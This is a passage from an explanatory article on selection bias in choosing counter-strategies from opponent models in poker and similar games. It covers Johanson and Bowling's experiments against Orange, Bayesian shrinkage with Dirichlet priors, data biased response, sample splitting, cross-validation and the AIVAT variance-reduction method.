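The gap was probably much larger for PsOpti4. A graph of payoffs against its model in the abstract game has a scale that runs to 260 mb/h. If the curve nearly fills that scale, the best response was predicted to win about 250 mb/h, compared with the 137 it won in full hold'em. Sampling error and the abstraction could each account for some of this difference. PsOpti4 used its own abstraction, and the model merged hands that PsOpti4 may have played differently.

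### A million games of Orange

Johanson and Bowling removed the abstraction problem by choosing an opponent that their model could represent. They built a version of Orange, a program that had played in the first Man-Machine Poker Championship in 2007. Orange plays an equilibrium strategy for a game in which the winner receives 7% more than usual and the loser pays the normal amount, which makes it a little too aggressive in ordinary poker. The best response within the abstraction wins 28 mb/h from it.

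They recorded one million games between Orange and Probe, the program that never folds, and built the model from frequencies with the usual always-call default. They then computed restricted Nash responses to this model for nine values of *p* from 0 to 1, five of them 0.9 or higher, and measured the strategies' payoffs against the model and against Orange.

As *p* rose, the payoff against the model kept climbing. The payoff against Orange became markedly worse.

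The payoff against the model can never fall as *p* rises, because a higher *p* gives that payoff more weight in the calculation. If the model had matched Orange exactly, the payoff against Orange would have been the same, so its decline must come from differences between Orange and the model.

The predicted payoff also seems to have passed 28 mb/h, more than any strategy in the abstraction could really win. Johanson and Bowling do not report its highest value, but their graph's scale runs to 50 mb/h. A slide from their talk extends the curve to more exploitable strategies, on a scale that runs to 60. Unless they left much of both graphs empty, the highest prediction was nearly twice the true maximum. The scale of their graph of payoffs against Orange itself stops at 20.

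Because the maximum is known, the shortfall can be split into the two parts from the inequality in the previous section. If the prediction reached about 50 mb/h, it was about 22 mb/h more than even the best response could have won. The true payoff was at most 20 mb/h, so the chosen counter-strategy won at least 8 mb/h less than the best response would have. These figures are rough readings from graphs, and they come from one record, whereas the inequality is about the average over many.

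Johanson and Bowling repeated the experiment with records of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 games. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising *p* made the counter-strategy both easier to exploit and less profitable against Orange, so a player with that little data would have done better to ignore it and play the equilibrium strategy. The scale on their graph of these results extends down to −120 mb/h, so the worst strategies lost several times as much to Orange as the best response could have won.

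They also replaced the million games against Probe with a million games of Orange against itself, and found the self-play data to be of no use for computing restricted Nash responses. Self-play provides the most observations in the situations that Orange usually reaches, but Orange avoids some lines of play against itself. In those lines, the model has no data and uses its default, which is to always call. A counter-strategy can still lead Orange into them, and will do so if always calling looks exploitable.

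### What makes the payoff fall

Sampling noise, default actions and unequal amounts of data could each contribute to the falling curve. The experiments separate them only in part.

Sampling noise can lower the true payoff even when the model is right on average. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, a player with the jack should check, so an unlucky sample can only move them to the worse action. Orange's opponents are in a similar position. Orange plays so close to equilibrium that the best response gains only 28 mb/h, while a player who leaves equilibrium by following the model's errors can lose far more.

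Under the formula for independent normal errors, by contrast, a higher prediction always meant a higher expected payoff. But that formula assumes a fixed population of candidates, and raising *p* changes the population by admitting strategies that are more exploitable. These strategies earn less against most opponents unless the model is right about the weakness they target.

The self-play result suggests that the default actions contribute to overfitting. The data became useless even though the opponent and the number of games stayed the same and only the situations covered by the record changed. Errors in the observed frequencies must matter too, because the counter-strategies still overfitted when Johanson and Bowling removed the defaults in one version of data biased response, a later method that adjusts trust in the model at each information set.

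Those frequencies are based on very unequal amounts of data. Bard and colleagues count 3.6 million information sets in a five-class abstraction like the one used for Orange, about half of them for each player. A million games contain perhaps a few million decisions by Orange, and many of these fall in the same early situations. Late in a hand, the model may rely on one or two observations. If Orange's only recorded action in some situation is a single fold, the model predicts that it always folds there, and the best response will bluff every time. This resembles the invented example in the previous section, where poorly observed strategies had the highest predictions and the lowest true payoffs.

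Bard and colleagues provide more direct evidence about sparse data. Their opponent sorted its cards into eight classes per round and played as if every win paid 25% extra. They modelled it with five, eight and twelve classes, using records of 10,000 to 10 million games. They then computed data biased responses that were equally exploitable in the abstract game. Only the eight-class model could represent the opponent correctly without splitting the data more finely than necessary.

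With 10,000 or 100,000 games, the five-class model nevertheless led to higher winnings. The eight-class model caught up at a million games and was ahead at 10 million. The twelve-class model did poorly throughout. So with short records, too few observations per information set did more harm than a permanent error in the form of the model. However, the comparison does not isolate selection bias. Data biased response also exploits less where it has few observations, so a sparse model would have lowered winnings even if it had caused no mistaken choices.

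The Orange experiment contains a partial control for selection. The strategy at *p* = 0 does not depend on the model, so selection cannot explain any gap between its payoffs against the model and against Orange. The part of the gap that appears as *p* rises comes from choosing strategies for their predicted payoffs. This is good evidence that the search tends to select strategies that benefit from errors in the model, but those errors may be sampling noise or wrong defaults. A second record of a million games would help distinguish the two, because its sampling errors would be new, while most of the situations that Orange never reaches would still be missing. Johanson and Bowling do not report such a comparison.

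### A gap that selection did not cause

A recent experiment outside poker produced a large gap from the start. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of donations and reputations. In each interaction, one player decides how much to give, which lowers their own payoff and raises the recipient's by more. The recipient then rates the donor, and the rating can affect what others give the donor later. Full cooperation earns each player 4.5 points per interaction on average.

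In the relevant test, Lin and colleagues had a learning program play against two opponents with fixed strategies. The program first played 100 episodes with random donations and trained neural networks to predict how the opponents would donate and rate. It then froze these models and improved its own strategy over 400 rounds of training, using the models to calculate which changes would raise its payoff. The researchers measured the strategy's payoff against both the models and the real opponents throughout training.

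The payoff was about 1.0 point per interaction higher against the models than against the real opponent in every round, including the measurement before the first update to the strategy. The program had not yet used the models to choose anything, so selection could not have caused the gap. The gap should also have grown during training if the program had increasingly exploited errors in the models, but it stayed about the same, like the unrecorded house fee in the previous section.

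Another explanation, from Lin and colleagues, is that training led the strategy into a region where the models' errors were small but consistently positive, and that these errors built up over about 50 interactions. Across an even grid of inputs, the errors averaged about zero and never exceeded 0.012, far too little to account for the gap directly. They could build up, because each rating affects later donations, but training cannot explain a gap that existed before it began. A constant bias in the models, or in the way the simulated game used them, fits the measurements better.

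The bias did little harm to the choice of strategy. In seven of the ten runs, the method learned to vary its donations with the recipient's reputation, as the best response requires. Those seven runs averaged 3.06 points per interaction against the real opponents, 94% of what the same method earned when given the opponents' true strategies. Their predicted payoffs were still about a third too high.

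## Bayesian shrinkage of the opponent model

A player who knows that the highest predicted payoff is usually too high can lower it before relying on it, but it is hard to decide by how much. In a Bayesian approach, the size of the correction depends on the amount of data and on the prior, a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies that represents what the player believed before seeing the recorded games. Bayes' rule combines the prior with those games to give a posterior distribution, and the posterior mean of a payoff is its average over that distribution. Smith and Winkler propose ranking the options by posterior mean and using the highest posterior mean as the forecast.

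### Why the forecast is right on average

Let D be the recorded games, and let m(*a*) = E[u(*a*, σ) | D] be the posterior mean payoff of strategy *a*. The player chooses *k*, the strategy with the highest m.

1. The player works out *k* from D alone, so anyone who knows D also knows *k*.
2. Given D, the true payoff of *k* therefore averages E[u(*k*, σ) | D], which is m(*k*), the forecast.
3. The expected disappointment is zero for every D, so it is also zero on average over all possible records.

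*What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) proves the result in this form without assuming a particular distribution. The second step does not use the fact that *k* has the highest posterior mean. Any other rule for choosing a strategy from D would also give an accurate forecast, because the forecast already accounts for everything that influenced the choice.

Posterior means also lead to better choices. Let *j* be the strategy with the highest raw prediction. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the average true payoff of *k* minus that of *j* equals the average of m(*k*) − m(*j*), which cannot be negative because *k* has the highest m. Both results require the prior to match how often the player meets each kind of opponent.

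### The normal and Dirichlet formulas

Smith and Winkler's simplest version uses the formula from the regressional Goodhart effect to correct the forecast. With normal true payoffs X that average μ and independent normal errors Z, the posterior mean for a prediction *y* is

μ + *w*(*y* − μ), where *w* = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's version first subtracts any known systematic error from *y*.

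The variance of an average falls in proportion to the number of observations, so we can write Var(Z) as *c*/*n*. The weight then becomes

*w* = *n*/(*n* + *s*), with *s* = *c*/Var(X).

The constant *s* is the number of observations at which noise and real differences between candidates contribute equally to the predictions. With fewer than *s* observations, the prior mean gets more than half the weight.

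A player can also shrink the opponent model itself, before computing any payoffs. The usual prior for this is the Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters act like counts from imaginary earlier games. Suppose the prior gives action *a* a count of αₐ, and these counts add up to *s*. If the opponent then takes action *a* in *nₐ* of *n* observations, its posterior mean probability is

(*nₐ* + αₐ) / (*n* + *s*).

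This is a weighted average of the observed frequency, with weight *n*/(*n* + *s*), and the prior mean, with weight *s*/(*n* + *s*).

With a prior count of 10 for each throw (*s* = 30), the rock-paper-scissors record of 12 rocks, 10 papers and 8 scissors gives posterior probabilities of 22/60, 20/60 and 18/60. The predicted payoff of paper is then 22/60 − 18/60, or 0.067, half the raw prediction of 0.133. The predicted payoffs of the other two replies also halve, so paper is still the best reply.

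The mean of this prior gives each throw the same probability, but some mixtures of throws are more likely than others. Under this prior, about two thirds of opponents throw rock between 25% and 42% of the time. A prior under which every mixture is equally likely has a count of 1 for each throw, and the resulting forecast for paper is 0.121.

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) proves that a strategy's payoff against the posterior mean strategy equals its average payoff over the whole posterior distribution. A program can therefore replace the raw frequencies with the shrunken frequencies of the posterior mean and compute a best response as before.

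Ganzfried warns that, in a game with several moves, averaging the action probabilities separately at each information set does not generally preserve expected payoffs. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be a player who always raises or one who never raises. The chance of two raises in a row is one half, but averaging separately gives ½ × ½, or one quarter. Averaging separately works if the prior treats the information sets as independent and the player sees all the cards after every hand.

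### Accurate over a population of opponents

Raw predictions have a selection bias even against a single fixed opponent. Posterior means remove this bias only when we average over opponents as well as records, so they can still be wrong on average against a particular opponent.

Suppose the player's opponents follow the prior with *s* = 30 and the player records 30 games against each. The highest raw prediction then averages about 0.215, while the chosen reply earns about 0.107 and the shrunken forecast also averages 0.107.

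However, against an opponent who throws at random, the shrunken forecast averages 0.077 and the true payoff is 0. Against one who throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast averages about 0.15, while the chosen reply earns about 0.27. The shrunken forecast is thus too high against random opponents and too low against very predictable ones. These errors cancel when the two kinds of opponent occur as often as the prior assumes.

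*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg et al., 2025) makes a related distinction for product experiments at Meta. A Bayesian estimate with a good prior needs no further correction if a company tests many different changes and launches the ones that do well, but it does if the company tests one change many times and estimates the effect from only the successful tests. A player would create the second situation by recording ten sessions against the same opponent and keeping only the one with the highest predicted payoff. The posterior would then leave out nine sessions that had influenced the choice.

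### When shrinkage changes the choice

Paper stayed the best reply because all three predictions shrank towards 0 by the same proportion. The ranking can change when some predictions are based on fewer observations than others. Suppose two strategies have a prior mean payoff of 0, and *s* is 20.

| Raw prediction | Observations | Weight on the data | Shrunken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
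| 0.20 | 200 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

The first strategy has the higher raw prediction, but the second has the higher posterior mean. Choosing by posterior mean makes a poker player less likely to follow a line of play whose predicted profit comes from a few lucky observations.

Shrinkage can also change the choice when only one option depends on the model. In the Kuhn poker example, the player bluffed with the jack because the opponent had called only 5 of 20 bets with the queen, below the break-even rate of one third. With prior counts of six calls and six folds, the estimate becomes 11/32, or 0.344, and the player checks. Checking is right if the opponent really calls 40% of the time. If the true rate is 25%, checking costs the player an average of 0.125 chips each time they hold the jack.

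### Unseen cards

Ganzfried and Sun work out how to update the counts when the opponent's cards stay hidden. In their small game, the opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack, and makes a big or a small bet. The prior counts are 10 big bets and 3 small ones with the king, and 4 big and 9 small with the jack. The opponent then makes a big bet and never shows the card.

The prior probability of a big bet is 10/13 with the king and 4/13 with the jack, so after a big bet the card is a jack with probability 4/14. Without seeing the card, the player raises the estimated chance of a big bet with the jack from 0.308 to 0.322. If the player had seen a jack, the estimate would have risen to 0.357.

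After many such hands, the exact posterior has a term for each way of dividing the observed bets among the possible cards. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of possible hands and actions, so the exact method suits only small games.

The usual shortcut, Bayesian best response, draws a few complete strategies from the prior before play begins. It weights them by their posterior probabilities and responds to the weighted average. Ganzfried shows that this can give the wrong model even with unlimited data. In his example, the opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and the program has drawn three strategies:

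| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of the three strategies matches the opponent exactly, but over a long record the posterior concentrates on the single strategy that makes the record most likely. When the record has equal numbers of each throw, that is the strategy whose three throw probabilities have the largest product. After 300 such games, the first strategy is more than 600 times as probable as the third. The program then estimates that the opponent throws rock only 20% of the time, so it throws scissors, with a predicted payoff of 0.20 a game and an actual average payoff of zero. Drawing the sample had in effect replaced the original prior with one that contained only three strategies, none of them the opponent's.

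Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the posterior mode, the strategy with the highest posterior density. He proves that this estimate converges to the opponent's true strategy, provided the player keeps using strategies that together reveal all of the opponent's play. Always playing a best response to the current model may leave some of that play unobserved.

In his Kuhn poker experiment, with opponents drawn from the prior, this method was earning 0.573 chips a hand after 3,000 hands against each opponent. Bayesian best response with ten sampled strategies was earning 0.557, and the best possible result was 0.576.

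The mode is easier to compute than the mean but lacks the mean's guarantee about disappointment. Ganzfried gave each action a prior count of 2. If a player sees one call at an information set with two actions, the posterior mean probability of calling is 3/5 and the mode is 2/3. The mode shrinks less toward the prior, so forecasts based on it can still be too high on average. The difference between the mode and the mean disappears as observations accumulate. Ganzfried reports true payoffs, which show that the method chooses well but not whether its forecasts were accurate.

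### Data biased response

Johanson and Bowling use a similar weight on the data but do something different with the rest. Their method, data biased response, is a variant of the restricted Nash response, which trusts the whole model equally. Data biased response sets the level of trust separately at each information set:

1. Count the observations *n* of the opponent at each information set.
2. Convert *n* into a confidence between 0 and a chosen maximum, Pmax.
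3. Set up a modified game. Whenever the opponent reaches an information set, they must follow the model with a probability equal to that confidence, and may otherwise play as they like.
4. Compute an equilibrium of the modified game. The player's half of it is the counter-strategy.

Where there are no observations, the confidence is 0 and the opponent is free to choose any action, so the method does not need to assume that the opponent always calls there.

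Johanson and Bowling tried four ways of converting observations into confidence. The table gives the values when Pmax is 1.

| Function | 0 observations | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0-10 Linear | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-Curve | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The 1-Curve function is *n*/(*n* + *s*) with *s* = 1, the same weight that Dirichlet shrinkage gives to the data. Shrinkage gives the remaining weight to a prior mean, such as equal probabilities for every action, while data biased response gives it to an opponent who plays whatever is worst for the player.

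In the rock-paper-scissors example with *s* = 30, both methods give the 30 observed games a weight of one half. With shrinkage, the player throws paper every time and expects a payoff of 0.067. In data biased response, the opponent can use the free half of its play to even out its three throws, so the player also throws each equally often and expects 0. If the observed frequencies stayed the same, the player would need more than 150 games before leaving equilibrium under this method.

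Johanson and Bowling prove that this caution can be interpreted in Bayesian terms. Suppose the player considers every prior that consists of independent Dirichlet distributions, one for each information set, with prior counts adding up to at most *s* at each. Each prior gives every strategy a posterior mean payoff. Data biased response with confidence *n*/(*n* + *s*) finds the strategy that maximizes its lowest posterior mean payoff across these priors.

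The proof compares the possible posterior mean strategies with the strategies the opponent can produce in the modified game. A prior of strength *s* gives a posterior mean that puts weight *n*/(*n* + *s*) on the observed frequencies and the rest on the prior mean. The prior mean can be any strategy, just as the opponent can use any strategy when free. Weaker priors give posterior means closer to the data, and the opponent can produce these too. The worst prior in the set therefore corresponds to the worst opponent in the modified game. The method would give an ordinary best response to the posterior mean if the set contained only one prior, and an equilibrium strategy if it contained every possible prior.

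A player could therefore use the value of the modified game as a cautious forecast. If the right prior is in the set, the forecast cannot be too high on average, though it may be much too low. The set leaves out some plausible priors, because independent distributions cannot represent the belief that an opponent who bluffs often in one situation probably bluffs often in others.

### What the four versions show about overfitting

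Johanson and Bowling tested how the method's payoff against Orange changed as Pmax rose, using the same kind of record as in their restricted Nash experiment. The 1-Step version overfitted, as restricted Nash response had, but the 10-Step, 0-10 Linear and 1-Curve versions did not, even when Pmax was 1.

The 1-Step version uses no default actions, so its overfitting must come from errors in the observed frequencies. Its confidence function differs from the 10-Step version's only at information sets with one to nine observations, so trusting those small counts must have caused the overfitting. The model used the same card classes as Orange, so its errors at those information sets probably came from sampling noise. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that searching for the best response to noisy frequencies lowers the true payoff.

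Johanson and Bowling's results are weaker evidence that shrinkage works. The three successful versions gave less weight to small counts, but they also replaced the model with a worst-case opponent where counts were small. Johanson and Bowling did not test a version that gave the remaining weight to a prior mean, so the benefit may come partly from the added caution. They also judged overfitting by the payoff against Orange, which does not show whether the predictions were accurate.

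The method also needed less data than restricted Nash response, which had done worse than equilibrium play with records of 100 or 1,000 games. With records that short, the 0-10 Linear version gained very little from Orange, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as Pmax was below 1. A million games of Orange against itself were also useful to the 0-10 Linear version, though it did better with games of Orange against Probe.

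### When the prior is wrong

The main objection to Bayesian shrinkage is that nobody knows the right prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* illustrates the problem with a very flat prior, which makes posterior means almost the same as raw predictions. The posterior means can still be proved free of selection bias, while the raw predictions cannot, because the proof averages over opponents drawn from the player's own prior. If true payoffs varied as widely as such a prior implies, the best counter-strategy would usually be obvious and mistakes would be rare. If they vary less, the posterior mean of the chosen counter-strategy is still too high.

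The earlier rock-paper-scissors population can show how much this matters. The opponents follow the prior with *s* = 30, and the player has 30 games against each but may assume a different *s*.

| Assumed *s* | Average forecast | Average true payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 0.215 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.107 |
| 30 (correct) | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 300 | 0.020 | 0.107 |

A prior that is too weak leaves most of the bias in place, and one that is too strong reverses it. The true payoff is the same in every row because all these priors lead to the same throw, so the wrong *s* makes only the forecast inaccurate here. When the options have different numbers of observations, or the prior mean is wrong, the player may also choose a worse strategy.

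Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper with the same title as the 2025 one, simulated several errors in the prior. With the correct prior, shrinkage removed the selection bias across 10,000 simulated experiments. When the true effects averaged more than the prior assumed, shrinkage made the estimates too low, and the underestimation grew with the size of the error. When the true effects had much heavier tails than the normal prior, shrinkage did worse than no correction.

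In a third test, an experiment had to do well on two measures to pass, but the estimate used only one of them. If the true effects on the two measures are positively correlated, doing well on one is evidence of a larger true effect on the other. An estimate that ignores this evidence shrinks too far.

More data will not always help, because *n*/(*n* + *s*) approaches 1 as *n* grows and the correction disappears, even if the model has a permanent flaw. The dose example from Bastani and colleagues had no noise, so shrinkage based on sampling noise would not have changed the false prediction.

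A strategy can be exploitable even when its predicted payoff is accurate. Shrinkage lowered the predicted payoff of always throwing paper, but that strategy is as exploitable as before. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) notes that when the model is inaccurate, the best response to it may lose even to the opponent being modeled.

Ganzfried and Sun reply that small errors in the model can cause only small errors in the payoff. If no payoff exceeds M in size and the opponent has N complete strategies, errors below ε/(MN) in each strategy's probability change the payoff by less than ε. In rock-paper-scissors, errors below 0.05 in each probability can change it by less than 0.15. But the number of complete strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game, so in a game with many moves the permitted error is far smaller than one could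 achieve with any realistic record of play.

They also suggest combining the two kinds of protection by shrinking the model to its posterior mean and then computing a restricted Nash response to it instead of a best response. They think it is too pessimistic to assume a completely free opponent when the player has good reason to trust the model, and would prefer to assume one who can deviate only slightly from it.

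### Learning the prior from data

Smith and Winkler handle an uncertain prior mean with a hierarchical prior, which treats that mean as another unknown to estimate. Each estimate then shrinks towards a weighted average of the original prior mean and the average of all the estimates. In poker, for example, frequent calls by an opponent in common situations could raise the expected calling rate in rare ones. This is a milder form of pooling, since each information set keeps its own count and its estimate moves away from the shared mean as observations accumulate.

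A player can also use past results to set the strength of the prior. But they usually know the true payoffs only of the strategies they played, which are the ones with high predictions. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö show that relying on these results alone can be seriously misleading. In a simulation of 100 decisions, 44% of the disappointment came from a systematic error in the estimates and the rest from selection. An ordinary regression on the chosen options attributed all of it to systematic error, while a method that also used the estimates for the rejected options attributed 49%.

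They then applied this method to 5,610 highway projects in California, where the state usually hired the lowest bidder. The projects cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. Their model attributes about 67% of the overrun to selection (95% interval 49–82%) and 24% to systematic error (0–45%), so both estimates are imprecise. A player with a similar history of counter-strategies would need to keep the predictions for the strategies they rejected. Without those predictions, the player could mistake selection bias for a fixed error and subtract the same amount from every forecast.

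Mudd and colleagues' reply to the problem of heavy tails is local shrinkage, which they introduced in 2025. An ordinary normal prior has one variance, τ, for every experiment. They multiply τ by a factor that depends on the individual result. With a prior mean of 0, the effective prior variance for an estimate *y* is

(*y*² + τ)/4.

A large estimate therefore gets a wide prior and shrinks less. The earlier poker illustration had true payoffs with a standard deviation of 30 mb/h and errors with a standard deviation of 40, and would give these forecasts:

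| Raw prediction (mb/h) | Ordinary shrinkage | Local shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 17 |
| 100 | 36 | 63 |
| 300 | 108 | 280 |

If true payoffs are normally distributed, the ordinary forecasts are correct and the local shrinkage forecasts are much too high when the predicted payoff is large. Local shrinkage does better when a few candidates are exceptionally good.

That was apparently the case at Meta. Mudd and colleagues compared the methods on 167 experiments that the company had repeated with new participants, using the second result as an approximation of the truth. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with the raw estimates, and local shrinkage by 21%.

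Local shrinkage may be harder to apply to counter-strategies because it assumes that the player knows how noisy each prediction is. If a wrong default action produces a very high prediction and the error estimate leaves out that source of error, the method will treat the prediction as a real opportunity and hardly reduce it. Mudd and colleagues recommend checking a prior by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real results. The repeated experiments at Meta were a stricter check because the original estimates did not use data from their participants.

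## Testing a chosen counter-strategy on data not used to choose it

The accuracy of a forecast corrected by shrinkage depends on its prior. A player who doesn't trust any prior can instead set aside some of the recorded games, choose a counter-strategy using the rest, and score it on the games set aside. Statisticians call this sample splitting, and they call the games set aside held-out data.

### Splitting one record

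A player plays 30 games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who throws at random. The player finds the best reply to the first 15 games, then works out what that reply would have scored in the other 15. The reply's predicted payoff from the first 15 games averages 0.846/√15, or about 0.218. Its score in the other 15 averages 0, which is its true payoff.

The reason is short. Call the halves D₁ and D₂, let *c* be the reply chosen from D₁, and let σ̂₂ be the frequencies in D₂. Given D₁, *c* is a fixed strategy. D₂ is independent of D₁, so σ̂₂ still averages out to the opponent's real strategy σ, and

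E[u(*c*, σ̂₂) | D₁] = u(*c*, σ).

The lucky throws that made *c* look good in the first half of the data have no effect on its score in the second half. Unlike a posterior mean, this score is right on average against each particular opponent.

The score is very noisy, though. Against a random opponent, the result of one game has a variance of 2/3, so the average of 15 games has a standard error of 0.211, almost as large as the bias that the split removed. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes more than 1,600 held-out games.

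Choosing from half the data also leads to worse choices. Against the earlier opponent, who throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a reply chosen from 15 games earns about 0.22 on average, while one chosen from 30 earns about 0.27. The player can recover this loss by choosing again from all 30 games after the test. But the held-out score still measures the payoff of a strategy chosen from 15 games, so in this example it underestimates the payoff of the final strategy by about 0.05 on average.

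### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation uses every game both to choose strategies and to test them. The player divides the record of games into *k* parts. For each part, the player chooses a strategy using the other *k* − 1 parts and scores it on the part left out. The result is the average of the *k* scores.

Each score is unbiased for the strategy it tests, but the *k* strategies may differ from each other and from the one the player chooses using the whole record. The average score therefore estimates the payoff from choosing a strategy in this way using a shorter record. For the opponent just described, it averages about 0.22 with two parts and closer to 0.27 with ten.

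For a particular record, the cross-validated score can be far from the true payoff. In the earlier record of 12 rocks, 10 papers and 8 scissors, paper remains the best reply whichever single game the player leaves out. So paper plays against all 30 throws, winning 12 and losing 8, and its cross-validated score is +0.133, the same as the uncorrected prediction.

In a record with 10 of each throw, leaving out a rock makes rock the rarest throw in the other 29 games, so scissors becomes the best reply, and scissors loses to the rock left out. Leaving out a paper or a scissors also leads to a reply that loses to the omitted throw, so the score is −1 in all 30 games. Over all the records that a random opponent might produce, such errors cancel and the cross-validated score averages 0. The correction comes entirely from records in which leaving out a single game can change the choice.

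### Using the same test again

A held-out score is an unbiased estimate of a strategy's payoff if the strategy was fixed before the test. If the player tests several strategies and keeps the one with the highest score, selection biases that score upward again.

In limit hold'em, the standard deviation of a single hand is about 6,000 mb/h, so a test of 10,000 hands has a standard error of 60 mb/h. If ten strategies are equally good and each plays its own 10,000 hands, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 92 mb/h, which is more than a strong player can hope to win. The bias rises to about 150 mb/h with 100 strategies, and falls to about 9 mb/h with ten strategies and a million hands each.

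The bias is smaller if all the strategies play the same deals, since a run of good cards then helps all of them and has less effect on which one scores highest.

Repeatedly adjusting a strategy on held-out data is harder to account for than choosing from a list of ten candidates. In the earlier game with coloured lights, a player could try all three replies to each colour on the held-out games and keep whichever scored best. After going through all *K* colours, they would have fitted the whole strategy to the held-out data, and the bias would again be about 0.846√(*K*/*N*), where *N* is now the number of held-out games.

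One remedy is to test the winner once more on new hands. Another is to demand a wider margin of safety when there are more candidates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, do this for controllers, programs that decide how far to depart from a fixed baseline strategy in order to exploit an opponent. They list M controllers in advance, freeze them, and run each on complete practice sessions against G groups of opponents. A controller passes only if, for every group, its average loss on a scale from 0 to 1 stays below a set limit after they add

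√(ln(2MG/δ) / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of independent blocks of play for that group and δ is the accepted chance that any of the bounds is wrong.

The margin grows slowly as controllers are added because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With one group, 1,000 blocks and δ at 5%, the margin is 0.043 for one controller and 0.064 for 100. The formula covers only the controllers on the original list, so a player who invents another after seeing the results needs new data to test it. The method also limits losses rather than forecasting winnings, so it protects more against a bad choice than against an inflated prediction.

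### Removing luck from the score

All these tests would work better with less noise. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a match between the program Claudico and four professionals at no-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. After 80,000 hands over seven days, Claudico had lost more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Professionals consider that margin huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

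The action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT) estimates how much of a player's result came from luck and subtracts it. In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose our rough estimates of the cards' values are +0.5 chips for a king, 0 for a queen and −0.5 for a jack, which average to 0. If the player gets a king and wins one chip, the corrected result is 1 + (0 − 0.5) = 0.5. If they get a jack, the correction adds 0.5.

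Because each card comes with a known probability, these corrections average zero over many deals even if the values in the table are wrong. A poor table removes less of the luck, or may add noise, but it does not bias the result.

Earlier methods made such corrections for the cards. AIVAT also makes them for the player's own random choices, whose probabilities are known from the player's strategy. If the strategy bluffs one time in five and the bluff comes when the opponent is weak, the correction removes some of that luck. AIVAT also replaces the result of the observed hand with an average over all the private cards the player could have held in the same betting sequence, weighted by how likely the player was to reach that point with each. The opponent cannot see those cards, so the opponent's actions would have been just as likely whichever ones the player held.

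The method requires the opponent's private cards but not their strategy. Burch and colleagues compared it with the best combination of earlier methods. The table gives the standard deviation per hand, in chips, when only one player's strategy is known.

| Match | Raw result | Earlier methods | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, equilibrium strategy against itself | 3.51 | 1.93 | 0.006 |
| Leduc, equilibrium against random calls and raises | 5.76 | 4.30 | 1.44 |
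| No-limit hold'em, weak program against itself | 25.96 | 16.07 | 8.10 |
| No-limit hold'em, weak program against a stronger one | 26.31 | 16.05 | 8.30 |

The values came from equilibrium or near-equilibrium self-play, which explains the almost perfect result in the first row. The second row is closer to the case of a player exploiting a weak opponent, and AIVAT still removed 75% of the standard deviation there. In no-limit hold'em it removed 68%, so a test with AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

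If AIVAT worked equally well in limit hold'em, the bias in the best of ten scores would fall from 92 mb/h to about 30. Some bias would remain because the player would still be picking the highest of ten noisy scores.

A player testing a counter-strategy knows their own strategy, as AIVAT requires. They could even use the opponent model to compute the table of values. Errors in the model would then make the test noisier without biasing it, as long as the player fixed the table before playing the test hands.

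### When held-out games only provide a second model

In rock-paper-scissors, both players throw at once, so a recorded game shows what every reply would have scored. A poker record, however, does not show how the opponent would have answered a bet that nobody made. AIVAT avoids this problem because the player plays the counter-strategy. A player who has only old records can reweight the hands by how likely the counter-strategy would have been to produce them, as the next section describes, or fit a second opponent model to the held-out hands and compute the counter-strategy's payoff against that model.

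The second model requires no new games and its forecast has little noise, but Bastani and colleagues show that it may repeat the first model's errors.

They study policies that assign a treatment to each person according to the person's features. Past data include each person's outcome under the treatment they received, and a model predicts their outcomes under the others. They searched the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 and found 55 papers that used a model to choose a policy and reported how much the policy would improve outcomes. Of these, 53 also used a model to measure the improvement, and 35 used the same model for both. Only four fitted a second model to separate data.

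The second model's forecast for a policy is wrong by the model's average error over the people and the treatments the policy chooses for them. If those errors are only sampling noise from an independent sample, their average is zero in expectation and splitting works. If both models err in the same direction in the same places, the policy will tend to choose treatments that the first model overestimates, and the second model will overestimate them too. In the earlier example of the dose and the straight line, the data were unlimited, so any two halves would give the same line and the same false forecast.

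The straight line was the wrong kind of model, but the other example uses the right kind. A programme sends people to place A or place B, and a person with feature *x* has an average outcome of *bx* in either, so it makes no difference who goes where. Nearly everyone in the data went to B. The regression has one coefficient for *x* and another for the extra effect of *x* at B, and with so few people at A, it can't estimate precisely how *b* is divided between them.

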